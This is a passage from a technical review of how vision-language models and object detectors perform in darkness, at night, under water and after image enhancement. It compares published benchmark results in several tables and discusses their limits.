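Dimming alone did little harm down to four stops, a sixteenth of the light, with five of the six open models losing less than one point. Saxena and colleagues similarly measured a loss of only 1.6 points for their strongest darkening. Noise lowered the scores at every level, by 4 to 9 points even at two stops, a quarter of the light. The method may explain this large loss, since the shot noise seems to match a scene hundreds of times darker whatever the final brightness. A real camera two stops down would probably produce a much cleaner image.

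GPT-4o lost the least, 15.5 points at the darkest level. Larger open models did not reliably lose less than smaller ones, as Qwen3-VL-32B lost 42.4 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 31.3.

Much of the loss from dimming comes from unfamiliar pixel values rather than missing information. Park and colleagues showed this by passing the images through DarkIR, a network that brightens and cleans dark photographs, before giving them to the models. On images darkened by nine stops without noise, DarkIR brought all six open models back to within 3 to 6 points of their original accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision-8B rose from 52.2% to 72.6%. The few remaining brightness levels evidently held enough detail to answer most of the questions, but the models could not use that detail until DarkIR had spread the levels out.

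On noisy images, DarkIR helped only at the darkest level. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 62.2% at nine stops of darkening, but lowered it from 61.7% to 54.4% at six. The model therefore did better on the enhanced nine-stop images than on the enhanced six-stop ones, which were brighter to begin with. Park and colleagues suspect that enhancers are biased towards certain levels of darkness. They also tried three other enhancers, but the benefit again depended on the method and the darkness level, and none restored normal accuracy.

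Questions about room type and colour suffered most. As a baseline, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 answer from the text alone. The vision-language models did worse than this baseline at naming the type of room at nine stops, and on questions about colour from 7.5 stops. Colour is especially fragile because it depends on the differences between three channels, each with its own noise. The simulated read noise also shifts each channel by a different amount, which tints the picture, so some of the wrong answers about colour may correctly describe the tinted picture.

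### Finding a person at midnight

In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an easier task, saying whether a person is visible. They rendered one person at a time in a desert, in an open field or on a wharf, at distances of 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres, in morning, noon, evening and midnight light. They tested 16 open vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini, and the detector YOLO11x.

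A person in a midnight picture can be too dark to see, so people judged whether a person was visible in a sample of 2,000 pictures, and a program trained on their judgements labelled the rest. The main score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Yee and colleagues calculated F1 separately for "person" and "no person" and averaged the two. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over the three distances.

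| Model | Day accuracy (%) | Night accuracy (%) | Night F1 | F1 with software night vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | 99.5 | 78.8 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| gemma-3n-E2B-it | 99.5 | 77.0 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8 | 68.4 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 100.0 | 86.3 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

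Yee and colleagues report that no model reached an F1 of 0.8 at night. This is true of the averages, but gemma-3n-E4B-it scored 0.81 at 23 metres. The labelling program's output matched people's judgements with an F1 of only 0.84, so a model that judged every picture exactly as people do would score about 0.84, which is close to the 0.8 threshold.

The daytime results give only accuracy, apparently because every daytime picture shows a visible person. A model that always answered "yes" would then score 100% by day. At night it would still be right in most cases, but with an F1 just under 0.5. The scores of gemma-3-4b-it are close to this pattern, so its night accuracy, the highest of any model, is weak evidence that it can detect people in the dark. Other models clearly failed to detect people at night. At 5.4 metres, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 94.1% by day to 39.4% at night.

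The night vision in this test is ordinary image processing that amplifies the picture, evens out its colours, removes noise and increases local contrast. It raised the F1 scores of 16 of the 18 models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with it.

### When infrared removes colour

Many night-vision cameras provide their own light. Camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife, often switch at night to an infrared flash that animals barely notice. The flash makes up for the shortage of light, but the images lose their colour. Nearly all of the light is infrared, which the red, green and blue filters let through in similar amounts, so the three channels hold almost the same value. A classifier has to recognise the animal from its outline, markings and texture.

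An infrared picture also differs from a greyscale copy of a daytime photograph, because surfaces reflect infrared differently from visible light. Green leaves, for example, look fairly dark to the eye but are bright in near infrared. The 10.9 points that ResNet lost on greyscale ImageNet pictures are therefore only a rough guide to how much a classifier trained on daytime colour photographs would lose on infrared ones. A classifier trained on many infrared photographs would not face the same shift.

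### Driving after dark

Car detectors can lose more accuracy at night than in bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors (YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m, YOLO11m, Faster R-CNN and DETR) on 12,424 clear daytime pictures and tested them on another dataset with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Relative to clear daytime, their mAP fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The fog and night pictures come from the same dataset, and the detectors lost little in fog, so that dataset's different roads and cameras probably explain little of the night loss.

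The average overstates the night loss for the most common objects. It gives equal weight to cars, people, buses and trucks, but the 487 night pictures contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Scores for these two classes fell by 73% to 91%, compared with 22% to 34% for cars and 35% to 49% for people. YOLO11m's average score fell by 53.6% across all four classes and by 27% for cars and people alone, which is still a serious loss. The model found 36% of the people at night and 55% by day, but the share of its person detections that were correct was about the same.

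Small sample sizes affect other driving datasets too. *WorkIng* (2026), a study of highway work zones, leaves buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of its night scores because it had too few of them, and cautions against comparing its day and night averages directly. Detectors that used lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, beat the camera-only detector by day and by night.

A cleaner comparison of day and night needs pictures of the same road with the same objects on it. Wang and colleagues collected such pictures with a self-driving car that repeated its routes on a closed test field, past cars parked in fixed positions. Their 9,538 pairs of day and night pictures match to within a few centimetres, but the labels cover only cars.

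Mahin and colleagues tested detectors that had not been trained on any night pictures. Developers can add night driving to the training data or use network layers designed to withstand colour shifts, so these losses show how much worse detectors perform when developers do neither.

### Why navigation scores barely changed

*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences between day and night. In its benchmark, vision-language models guide five kinds of user past obstacles. The models predict movements for drones and four-legged robots, and write directions for humanoid robots, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight. The table shows a combined success score from 0 to 1.

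| Model | Day | Night | Poor visibility | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.195 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.260 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.047 |

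Four of the seven models scored slightly higher at night. Some of them scored too low in daytime to drop much further, but InternVL3.5-8B had the highest daytime score and scored nearly as high at night.

A better explanation is that the task requires little vision. The prompts for drones and four-legged robots include the coordinates of the goal and the obstacle, and which side to pass on, so a model that can plan a path from coordinates does not need a clear picture. InternVL3.5-8B steered the drone successfully on 64.2% of routes, but its written output named the wrong kind of obstacle on more than half of those successful routes.

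The day and night scores also come from scenes in different places. Every model did worse at dusk than at night, which suggests that darkness was not the main influence. The test has only 100 scenes, and if these follow the proportions of the full dataset, about 25 are at night and 13 at dusk. A few difficult routes could easily affect the scores more than the light does.

Street lighting and automatic exposure may also have helped. Hu and colleagues rebuilt their scenes from video, and a camera on a lit street lengthens its exposure until the picture is reasonably bright. Such footage could be far clearer than a room darkened by nine stops, but Hu and colleagues give no light levels to confirm this. They also inserted the obstacles by computer, less realistically than the surrounding scene, so a traffic cone at night may stand out more than a real one would.

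The contrast is harder to explain by saying that the simulations in DarkQA and SynDORBench exaggerate the effects of real darkness. The driving losses come from real photographs, and *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a clear gap between day and night in both real and rendered video. It compared 50 pairs of rendered indoor videos, identical except for the lighting, and 20 real pairs from Sofia. To match the real pairs, the person wearing the camera watched the daytime recording on a phone while repeating the walk at night. Some night scenes were lit only by flashlights or candles.

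Zhang and colleagues report that ten vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, performed consistently worse at night than by day. Results on rendered video closely tracked those on real video. In one example, the answer to what stood beside the sink changed from a frying pan by day to a knife block at night. Darkness does make models worse at answering questions about what they see when the scene is held fixed and they have no coordinates to rely on.

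There is much less evidence on the strongest recent models. GPT-4o, the best performer in DarkQA, dates from 2024, and Yee and colleagues deliberately tested only small models that could run quickly. Hu and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3.6 on 200 routes, and it steered the drone successfully 90% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the best open model. However, they did not separate its day and night results. Wu and colleagues give scores for GPT-5.5 on dark household scenes, but these do not isolate the effect of lighting either.

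## How well do models see under water?

Under water, some of the light from an object doesn't reach the camera, and the camera also picks up light that never touched the object. Both effects grow with distance, so two identical objects at different distances can appear in different colours in the same photograph.

### The underwater image equation

Water absorbs part of the light that crosses it and scatters another part off course. Each metre removes the same share of whatever light is left. If a share s gets through one metre, the share left after d metres is t = s^d. Particles in the water also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a haze over the scene. This veiling light grows with distance, because a longer stretch of water scatters more of it. Chen, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Domain Generalization for Underwater Object Detection*, give the usual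 equation for each colour channel:

recorded value = J × t + B × (1 − t)

J is the value the camera would record with no water in the way, and B is the colour of open water. t is close to 1 for a nearby object, so the camera records the object's own colour, but it falls towards 0 with distance and the pixel takes on the colour of the water.

The value of s depends on the water. *Underwater image filtering* (2020), a review, describes the ten types into which the oceanographer Nils Jerlov sorted natural waters, five oceanic and five coastal. In the clearest ocean water, type I, about 80% of red light, 96% of green and 98% of blue remain after each metre. In the murkier coastal type 5C, the figures are about 67%, 73% and 67%.

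Take a grey rock that would have a value of 0.40 in every channel without the water. Suppose that open water is blue in the ocean, (0.05, 0.30, 0.60), and green at the coast, (0.10, 0.35, 0.20). The equation then gives these colours:

| Water | Distance | Light left (red, green, blue) | Recorded colour of the rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ocean (type I) | 1 m | 80%, 96%, 98% | 0.33, 0.40, 0.40 |
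| Clear ocean (type I) | 5 m | 33%, 82%, 90% | 0.16, 0.38, 0.42 |
| Coastal (type 5C) | 1 m | 67%, 73%, 67% | 0.30, 0.39, 0.33 |
| Coastal (type 5C) | 5 m | 14%, 21%, 14% | 0.14, 0.36, 0.23 |

No single white balance suits both distances. To make the far rock in the ocean grey, the camera has to multiply red by about 2.4. The same setting turns the near rock bright red, at (0.80, 0.42, 0.39). A setting that suits the near rock leaves the far one blue-green, at (0.20, 0.39, 0.42). As Li, Skinner and colleagues (2017) note in *WaterGAN*, correction by the grey-world assumption can therefore give one object different colours when the camera views it from different positions.

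White balance also fails at a single distance, because it multiplies pixel values, whereas the veil adds to them. Five metres away in the coastal water, a black surface has a value of (0.09, 0.28, 0.17) instead of zero. The gains that make the rock grey turn this black surface into a bluish grey of (0.25, 0.31, 0.30). Given the distance at every pixel, software could subtract the veil and rescale the remainder, but this would amplify the camera's noise five to seven times. Murky water also reduces contrast. Without this correction, the rock and the black surface differ by only 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.40 in air.

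The example leaves out the water above the rock. Ten metres down in type I water, about 11% of the red daylight remains, compared with 66% of the green and 82% of the blue. This part of the colour shift is similar to the effect of a coloured lamp, and scaling each colour channel can largely correct it if everything is at the same depth.

The example is also simplified, because Jerlov's figures describe how daylight fades with depth, but a narrow beam from an object to a camera fades faster. The two need separate coefficients, as in *π-SUB* (2026), a collection of simulated underwater images.

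According to *Underwater Single Image Color Restoration Using Haze-Lines and a New Quantitative Dataset* (2018), the common claim that water removes red first holds only for oceanic water types. In the paper's coastal example, blue fades as fast as red, which leaves the picture green. A detector trained in one type of water may therefore encounter a different colour cast and loss of contrast in another.

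### Which conditions are hardest for detectors

In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) combined three public datasets of seabed photographs to find out which of these changes matter most. The combined dataset contains 18,852 images and 196,102 labelled sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish.

A program then sorted the images by eight properties. It estimated visibility from sharpness, contrast and fine detail, and illumination from overall brightness. It used the imbalance between the red, green and blue channels to label each image's colour as blue, green or natural. The other five properties describe the layout of the animals, their size, the background and the camera's angle.

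Wille and colleagues trained three detectors with different designs on 70% of the images and tested them on 20%, using the rest to choose the best version of each detector. They repeated this with five random divisions of the data. Their main score is mAP50, which counts a detection as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The table shows the difference in mAP50, in points.

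| Comparison | YOLO26n | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High over low visibility | 17 | 15 | 20 | 17 |
| Bright over dark | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blue over natural colour | 18 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Large over small animals | 17 | 7 | 23 | 16 |
| Complex over simple background | 13 | 15 | 17 | 15 |

Most of these gaps are unsurprising, since haze and blur weaken the edges of objects and dark images contain more noise. The advantage of complex backgrounds probably also comes from visibility. Nearly all the images with simple backgrounds had low visibility, because murky water hides the texture of the seabed.

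All three detectors did best on blue images, even though these were under-represented in the training data. Wille and colleagues suggest that this is because colour is correlated with other properties of the water. Green water often contains plankton and suspended particles that scatter light, while blue water is often clearer and better lit. This explanation fits their data, in which 60.1% of the blue images had high visibility, compared with 9.8% of all images, and 47.9% were bright, compared with 21.0%.

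Clear water is probably only part of the explanation, though. For every detector, the gap between blue and natural images was larger than the gap between high and low visibility. Even if all the blue images had been clear and all the natural ones murky, visibility would probably account for only about 17 of the 20 points. Differences in brightness, animals or sites may explain some of the rest. Comparing blue and natural images with equal visibility would help separate these causes. Wille and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the effects to single properties.

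The size of the colour gap also depends on the data and the score. In a preliminary study in April 2026, Wille and colleagues tested only YOLO26n, on 12,050 images. Its mAP50 was 92.7 on blue images and 83.7 on natural ones, a gap of 9 points. The gap was only 2.4 points on a stricter score, which averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

The "natural" label in that study was also a leftover category. It covered every image that did not meet the rules for blue or green, including strongly tinted ones with an intermediate ratio of blue to green, so a "natural" image does not necessarily look like a photograph taken in air.

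The detectors tolerated the blue cast, perhaps by discounting the tint or relying on shape, but this doesn't mean that the cast helps detection.

### What human annotators missed

People did best on natural colours. Wille and colleagues measured this with two sets of labels for the same photographs. The original labels come from RUOD, a widely used underwater dataset. The newer ones come from *RUOD-R* (Awad, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), for which professional annotators relabelled the photographs with the help of image enhancement and quality checks. The new labels mark 3.5 times as many objects and more than 140 times as many small ones.

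Wille and colleagues compared the two sets on 4,260 photographs containing their four kinds of animal. The number of labelled animals rose from 34,433 to 72,982, and the number of scallops almost quadrupled. They calculated a correction rate for each photograph by dividing the number of boxes added or removed by the number in the original set, so a rate of 1 means one correction per original box.

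| Condition | Average correction rate |
|---|---|
| Natural colour | 0.9 |
| Green | 2.0 |
| High visibility | 1.2 |
| Low visibility | 2.3 |
| Bright | 1.1 |
| Dark | 2.9 |

Blue photographs also needed significantly more corrections than natural ones. The annotators and the detectors therefore both did poorly in dark and murky scenes, but colour affected them differently.

However, colour had little influence on the annotators. On a rough measure of the share of variation each property explains, colour scored 1.3%, compared with 13.7% for the size of the animals and 11.5% for how crowded they were. Annotators are likely to miss some urchins when an image contains many small ones, whatever the lighting.

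Missing labels also distort detectors' scores. Awad and colleagues found that up to 38% of the detections counted as false alarms under the original RUOD labels were correct. Because the original annotators missed the most in dark, murky and green scenes, some of a detector's apparent false alarms there may be real animals.

Missing labels can also make a detector's score too high, because it isn't penalised for missing an animal that nobody labelled. RUOD-R was considerably harder for detectors than RUOD, mainly because it contains many more small and hidden objects. Wille and colleagues used the revised labels for the RUOD part of their detector test, but the labels in the other two datasets had not been revised in the same way.

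### Detectors at unfamiliar sites

Wille and colleagues trained their detectors on a mix of all conditions. A low score on dark images therefore shows that dark images are difficult, not that they were missing from the training data. To measure how well a detector transfers to new water, researchers have to keep whole sites or water types out of its training data.

The difference can be very large. *A data-centric framework for combating domain shift in underwater object detection* (Folkman, Pitt and Stantic) trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 on three datasets of fish and jellyfish, each split in two ways. One split assigned images to training and testing at random. The other kept all the images from one habitat, one place and date, or one video together in either training or testing. The table gives the range of mAP50 for the two detectors.

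| Dataset | What stayed together | Random division | Unseen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFish | Habitat | 96 | 42–47 |
| Moreton Bay fish | Place and date | 86–87 | 47–53 |
| Jellytoring | Video | 90–91 | 40–43 |

Some of this gap arises because the random division inflates the score. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the detector trains on near-copies of its test images. The lower scores on unseen groups are closer to what a biologist would get after moving the camera to a new reef.

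The variety of training habitats mattered more than the number of images. When Folkman and colleagues cut the DeepFish training set to 400 images but kept all its habitats, mAP50 fell by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. When they also cut the number of habitats from about nine to two, mAP50 fell by 10.6 points for Faster R-CNN and 15.2 for YOLOv8.

Plants, animals and camera angles change between habitats along with the water, so these losses do not measure the effect of colour alone. Appearance did contribute, since processing the images before detection recovered some of the loss.

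Piccolo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing the Deep*, tried to separate the effect of the water from that of the rest of the scene. They gathered 28,765 images from eight sources and trained YOLO11m to find fish of any kind. In each of two tests, they trained without one source and then tested on it. The sources left out were Luderick, which shows seagrass beds in fairly clear water with a strong green cast, and DeepFish, which is murkier. The scores below use the stricter average over several overlap thresholds. "Familiar sources" means held-back images from the sources used in training.

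| Source left out | Score on familiar sources | Score on the source left out | Share of fish found, familiar | Share of fish found, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luderick | 60.8 | 49.7 | 85% | 70% |
| DeepFish | 60.4 | 28.5 | 84% | 55% |

The detector's score fell by 11 points in a new habitat with a strong green cast and by 32 points on DeepFish. Piccolo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the layout of the scene rather than the murky water. DeepFish images contain few fish, and the researchers argue that a detector has trouble identifying a lone fish without others nearby or a rich background.

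Their measurements only partly support this. When they grouped images by the number of fish, the detector found the smallest share of fish in the images with the fewest, and grouping by murkiness or blur gave weaker and less consistent trends. But Luderick has even fewer fish per image than DeepFish, and the detector performed much better on it. The clearest difference between the two is the murkiness of the water, which Piccolo and colleagues rated at 0.95 for DeepFish and 0.32 for Luderick on a scale from 0 to 1. Murkiness may reduce detection most when a fish is alone, which would fit both findings.

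Crowding does not always help either. On a separate set of pictures from densely stocked fish farms, the same detector found only 32% of the fish, because they often hid one another. In tests by Wille and colleagues, RT-DETR scored 13 points higher in crowded scenes than in sparse ones, but Faster R-CNN scored 6 points lower. The researchers suggest that Faster R-CNN, which deletes overlapping boxes to avoid counting an object twice, sometimes deletes the box of a neighbouring object.

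In both studies, the detectors' performance dropped most where the water hid detail or the scene gave little context. The tint itself mattered less, since the detectors did well in blue water and moderately worse in green seagrass.

### Synthetic water types

Researchers seldom have labelled photographs of the same kinds of animal in many waters, so some have simulated new water conditions by computer. Their aim is domain generalisation, which means training a model on several known conditions so that it works in one that was not in its training data. *Robust Object Detection of Underwater Robot based on Domain Generalization* (Song, 2025) describes the goal as a general underwater detector that would work in any water once trained.

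An early attempt, *WQT and DG-YOLO* (Liu, Song and Ding, 2020), used software to make training pictures look as if they were taken in other waters. In the resulting test set, however, every water type contained the same scenes, which never happens in practice.

Chen and colleagues removed this flaw in S-UODAC2020. They divided 5,537 seabed photographs at random into seven groups of 791, then converted each group to a different water type with style transfer, a technique in which a network gives one picture the look of another. They took the styles for the first five types from the original dataset and the styles for the last two from the internet. The detector is trained on types 1 to 6 and tested on type 7. The table shows its mAP50 with several training methods.

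| Method | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.9 | 48.9 |
| Mixup | not tested | 40.9 |
| DANN | 37.3 | 53.9 |
| JiGEN | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DG-YOLO | 39.2 | not applicable |
| DMCL | 53.3 | 61.4 |

Mixup, which blends pairs of unrelated pictures, made Faster R-CNN worse. Chen and colleagues think the animals are already so blurred that blending makes them unrecognisable. DANN adds a second network that learns to identify the water type from the detector's internal features, and trains the detector to make this harder. This helped Faster R-CNN but harmed YOLOv3. JiGEN, which also trains the network to reassemble shuffled pieces of a picture, helped both detectors a little. DG-YOLO, which was designed for this problem, did worse than ordinary training.

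Chen and colleagues' own method, DMCL, performed best. It recolours each training picture to look like another of the six known water types, then blends the network's features for the original and the recoloured copy and penalises large differences between them. Recolouring alone raised Faster R-CNN's score from 48.9 to 58.2, which is 9.3 points of the full method's 12.5-point gain.

DMCL's advantage over ordinary training grew with the number of water types in the training data, from 0.7 points with two types to 3.4 with four and 12.5 with six. The smaller sets also contained fewer photographs, but ordinary training scored about the same with four types as with six, so the difference in advantage is probably due to variety. *Domain Similarity-Perceived Label Assignment for Domain Generalized Underwater Object Detection* (2024) later improved on DMCL's score and found that Mixup could hurt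 performance.

### Why style transfer is a weak substitute

Models that do well on S-UODAC2020 may not do well in the sea. Wille and colleagues object that style transfer changes a picture's appearance but not the physical conditions that go with it. In real water, a green tint tends to come with particles, haze and certain kinds of seabed. A style-transfer network can put the same tint on a clear picture and a murky one, and both then count as the same water type in the benchmark.

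According to the image equation, the colour of a real underwater pixel depends on its distance from the camera, which an ordinary style-transfer network does not measure. The network also starts from photographs that already contain one kind of water, so it cannot bring back detail that the water hid. It leaves the animals, the seabed and the camera unchanged.

The test may also favour DMCL, because the test images were made with style transfer, which is also DMCL's most useful step. DMCL used a different network for this, and its training left out type 7, but both networks changed the look of a picture in a broadly similar way. A test on photographs from a new site would show how much of the gain is real.

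Simulators based on the physics of water can do better. Li and colleagues' WaterGAN starts with pictures taken in air and a measured distance for each pixel, then learns from real photographs how strongly the water at one site absorbs and scatters light. *PHISWID* (2024) uses Jerlov's figures for each wavelength and the camera's sensitivity, and adds marine snow, the drifting particles that show up as white specks. *π-SUB* renders every picture in all ten Jerlov water types and at several depths. It estimates distances with a neural network, so errors in those estimates also cause errors in the colours.

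A simulator's settings must also suit the water being simulated. *Opti-Acoustic Scene Reconstruction in Highly Turbid Underwater Environments* (2025) used an average open-water colour of (0.62, 0.81, 0.77) to imitate murky water in photographs from an indoor tank. That pale green is plausible for murky water. In the clear ocean of the earlier example, the grey rock five metres away should turn blue, but this colour would turn it slightly pink, at (0.55, 0.47, 0.44).

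Measurements are also incomplete. *WAT3R* (2026), which reconstructs underwater scenes in three dimensions, searched a worldwide database for matching measurements of light loss and scattering, and found enough for only six of the ten Jerlov types. It also had to assume that the water at each site was uniform. *π-SUB* reproduces the main, predictable effects of water, but leaves out complex scattering and random changes in the surroundings. A detector that withstands all ten simulated types has therefore not been tested in every condition it would encounter on a real dive.

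### General-purpose models under water

Vision-language models have already learned from enormous numbers of pictures, so they could get around the shortage of underwater training data. Several recent benchmarks test them on underwater images without further training.

*UWBench* (2025) tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several families of open models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Its tasks include describing an underwater picture and locating an object from a written description. *MarineEval* (2025) has 2,000 questions about marine images, covering 20 abilities. The researchers concluded from the results that the models still need to improve substantially.

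*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) tests a task closer to what a robot needs. The researchers used a single prompt to ask models with about 7 billion parameters to list the visible animals, vegetation, objects and trash. Models that were good at reasoning and at linking words to parts of a picture, such as those from Qwen and DeepSeek, tended to do better.

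A model may miss a fish because of the haze, or see it clearly and not know its species, so a low score on such questions does not show that the water is to blame. A model could also do well by recognising a coral reef and naming animals that usually live there. To isolate the effect of the water, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same scene with and without the water. They could use paired pictures like those in *π-SUB*, within the limits of its simulated water. None of the three benchmarks covers the strongest models of late 2026, so how well those models see in real murky water is still unknown.

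## Does correcting the image first help?

Image enhancement software can brighten murky, tinted or dark pictures, remove a colour cast or raise the contrast before a person or a model uses them. A developer can put an enhancer in front of any detector without changing the detector itself. Detectors already trained on similar unenhanced pictures mostly gain nothing from this, and some enhancers make them considerably worse, even though people often find the enhanced pictures much clearer.

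### The case for correction

The underwater image equation shows what an ideal correction would do. If software knew the share of light that gets through the water, t, and the colour of open water, B, it could work out the object's own colour:

J = (recorded value − B × (1 − t)) / t

A sea urchin would then look the same at any distance and in any water, so a detector trained at one site would get similar images at another.

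A single photograph doesn't give t or B directly, so physical methods estimate them from clues in the picture, such as blur. Simpler methods spread the pixel values over a wider range without modelling the physics. Many learned methods train a network on pairs of degraded and clean pictures. Nobody can photograph a reef without the water, so the clean pictures must come from another source, such as a simulator.

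Makam, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Domain-Invariant Visual Enhancement and Restoration (DIVER) Approach for Underwater Images*, did not need pairs. Their system sends dark pictures to a network that relights them and well-lit ones to a filter that rebalances the colour channels. It then adjusts contrast and hue, estimates the veil of scattered light and the light lost with distance, and corrects for both. It had the best or nearly the best image-quality scores on eight datasets, which ranged from shallow to deep and very murky water.

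DIVER also helped software that matches distinctive points from one frame to the next, which robots can use to track their own movement. The software found the same points more reliably in the corrected pictures. It follows fixed rules, so it can't learn from hazy examples as a detector can.

### Why a better-looking image can be worse for a model

Enhancement can only rearrange the values the camera recorded or fill gaps with guesses, and a network can learn much of the rearranging itself. The network's first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If white balance doubles the red channel and the network gives red a weight of 0.3, the effect is the same as giving the uncorrected red a weight of 0.6. A network can therefore learn a correction that is the same for every picture, but applying one that varies from picture to picture could still reduce what the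 network has to learn.

An image enhancer can guess missing colours wrongly. A photograph of a red starfish deep under water may contain almost no red, so the enhancer has to supply it. Some enhancers are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from good photographs. This training rewards plausible-looking pictures, even if the colours are wrong for that starfish.

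Raising the contrast also amplifies noise. If a murky picture uses only the levels from 100 to 130, stretching it to the full range of 0 to 255 multiplies both the noise and the difference in brightness between an urchin and the sand by 8.5. The smooth sand then looks speckled, and a detector could mistake the speckle for texture. An enhancer that smooths the speckle away may also blur the urchin's spines.

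Finally, enhancement can replace one distribution shift with another, because the ordinary photographs used to train the model don't have these side effects. Retraining the model on enhanced pictures removes that mismatch but cannot restore lost edges.

### Eighteen enhancers and seven detectors

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Is Underwater Image Enhancement All Object Detectors Need?*, tested whether enhancement helps when detectors are retrained on the enhanced images. They used URPC2020, a set of about 5,500 seabed photographs with labelled sea cucumbers, sea urchins, scallops and starfish. They ran the photographs through 18 enhancers: four that adjust the pixel values directly, three based on the physics of water, and eleven neural networks, five of them GANs. They trained seven detectors separately on the raw photographs and on each enhanced version, producing 133 trained detectors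 in all.

Every detector scored highest on raw images. The table shows AP, averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95%, for four of the detectors.

| Images | Faster R-CNN | TOOD | FCOS | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 43.5 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 35.2 |
| SGUIE (neural network) | 43.1 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 35.0 |
| ULAP (physics of water) | 43.1 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| CLAHE (local contrast) | 42.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 35.0 |
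| White balance | 42.6 | 44.4 | 30.5 | 34.3 |
| Histogram equalisation (overall contrast) | 41.1 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 32.6 |
| WaterGAN (GAN) | 41.0 | 42.4 | 20.8 | 31.5 |
| UGAN (GAN) | 39.0 | 40.8 | 36.1 | 30.1 |

The top scores are close together. For SSD, the best enhancer came within 0.1 points of the raw images, and Wang and colleagues trained each detector only once, so a second run might reverse that order. The FCOS results also look unreliable. White balance lowered FCOS's score by 10.9 points but the other six detectors' scores by only 0.4 to 1.0, which suggests that some FCOS training runs went badly. Still, raw images also came first for all seven detectors when the team repeated the test on RUOD with 16 of the enhancers, so the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

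When Faster R-CNN was the detector, SGUIE tied for the smallest loss on URPC2020, but on RUOD, the second dataset, it was the worst enhancer and lowered that detector's AP from 52.4 to 44.1. An enhancer that does little harm on one set of photographs may therefore do much more on another.

Wang and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN with three larger feature-extraction networks, and it still performed better on raw images than on enhanced ones each time. The best enhancer trailed raw images by 0.4 points with the smallest network and by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 points with the larger ones. These figures don't show a steady trend, although they report that the gap widened as the networks grew.

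Wang and colleagues sorted the detectors' mistakes by type. The most damaging were missed animals and patches of background mistaken for animals. With UGAN, Faster R-CNN's error score rose from 5.7 to 8.2 for missed animals and from 5.3 to 6.2 for background mistakes. They suggest that enhancement makes the seabed look more like the animals. It often turns the seabed black and white, and the sea cucumbers, urchins and scallops in these photographs are also black or white. Enhancement had almost no effect on the detection of easy animals, which the detectors found with high confidence.

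Image quality scores did not predict how well detectors performed. Across eight such scores, raw images had the worst average rank and histogram equalisation had the best, yet histogram equalisation lowered Faster R-CNN's detection score by 2.4 points. In a student thesis at Leiden University, Moerman likewise found that improving the quality scores of underwater video did not consistently improve object tracking.

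### Is the colour cast the main obstacle?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the colour cast is not the main obstacle to detection. CLAHE and ULAP left most of the green tint and were among the least harmful methods. Several networks removed the tint well without adding new ones, but the detectors used with them did no better. New colours seemed to do more harm than the original cast. WaterGAN, for example, turned a fairly uniform set of greenish pictures into a mixture of bluish, yellowish and purplish ones.

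This conclusion holds for a detector used in the same kind of water it was trained in. Each detector was trained and tested on the same kind of image, with photographs drawn at random from one dataset. A detector trained on green-tinted images learns to handle the tint, so removing it brings little benefit. The experiment can't show whether enhancement would help a detector trained in green water work in blue water, where correction ought to be most useful.

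There is some evidence that correcting the image first helps. Folkman and colleagues recovered part of the performance their detectors lost at unseen sites by processing the images first. *Beneath the Surface* (Awad, Saleem and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study, *Reveal of Domain Effect* (Chen, Lu and others, 2020), which found that restoring images brought no gain within familiar conditions but made performance more consistent across different ones. That study tried only one restoration method, so it shows that enhancement can help when the water changes, but it doesn't show which methods help.

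### Gains on single images

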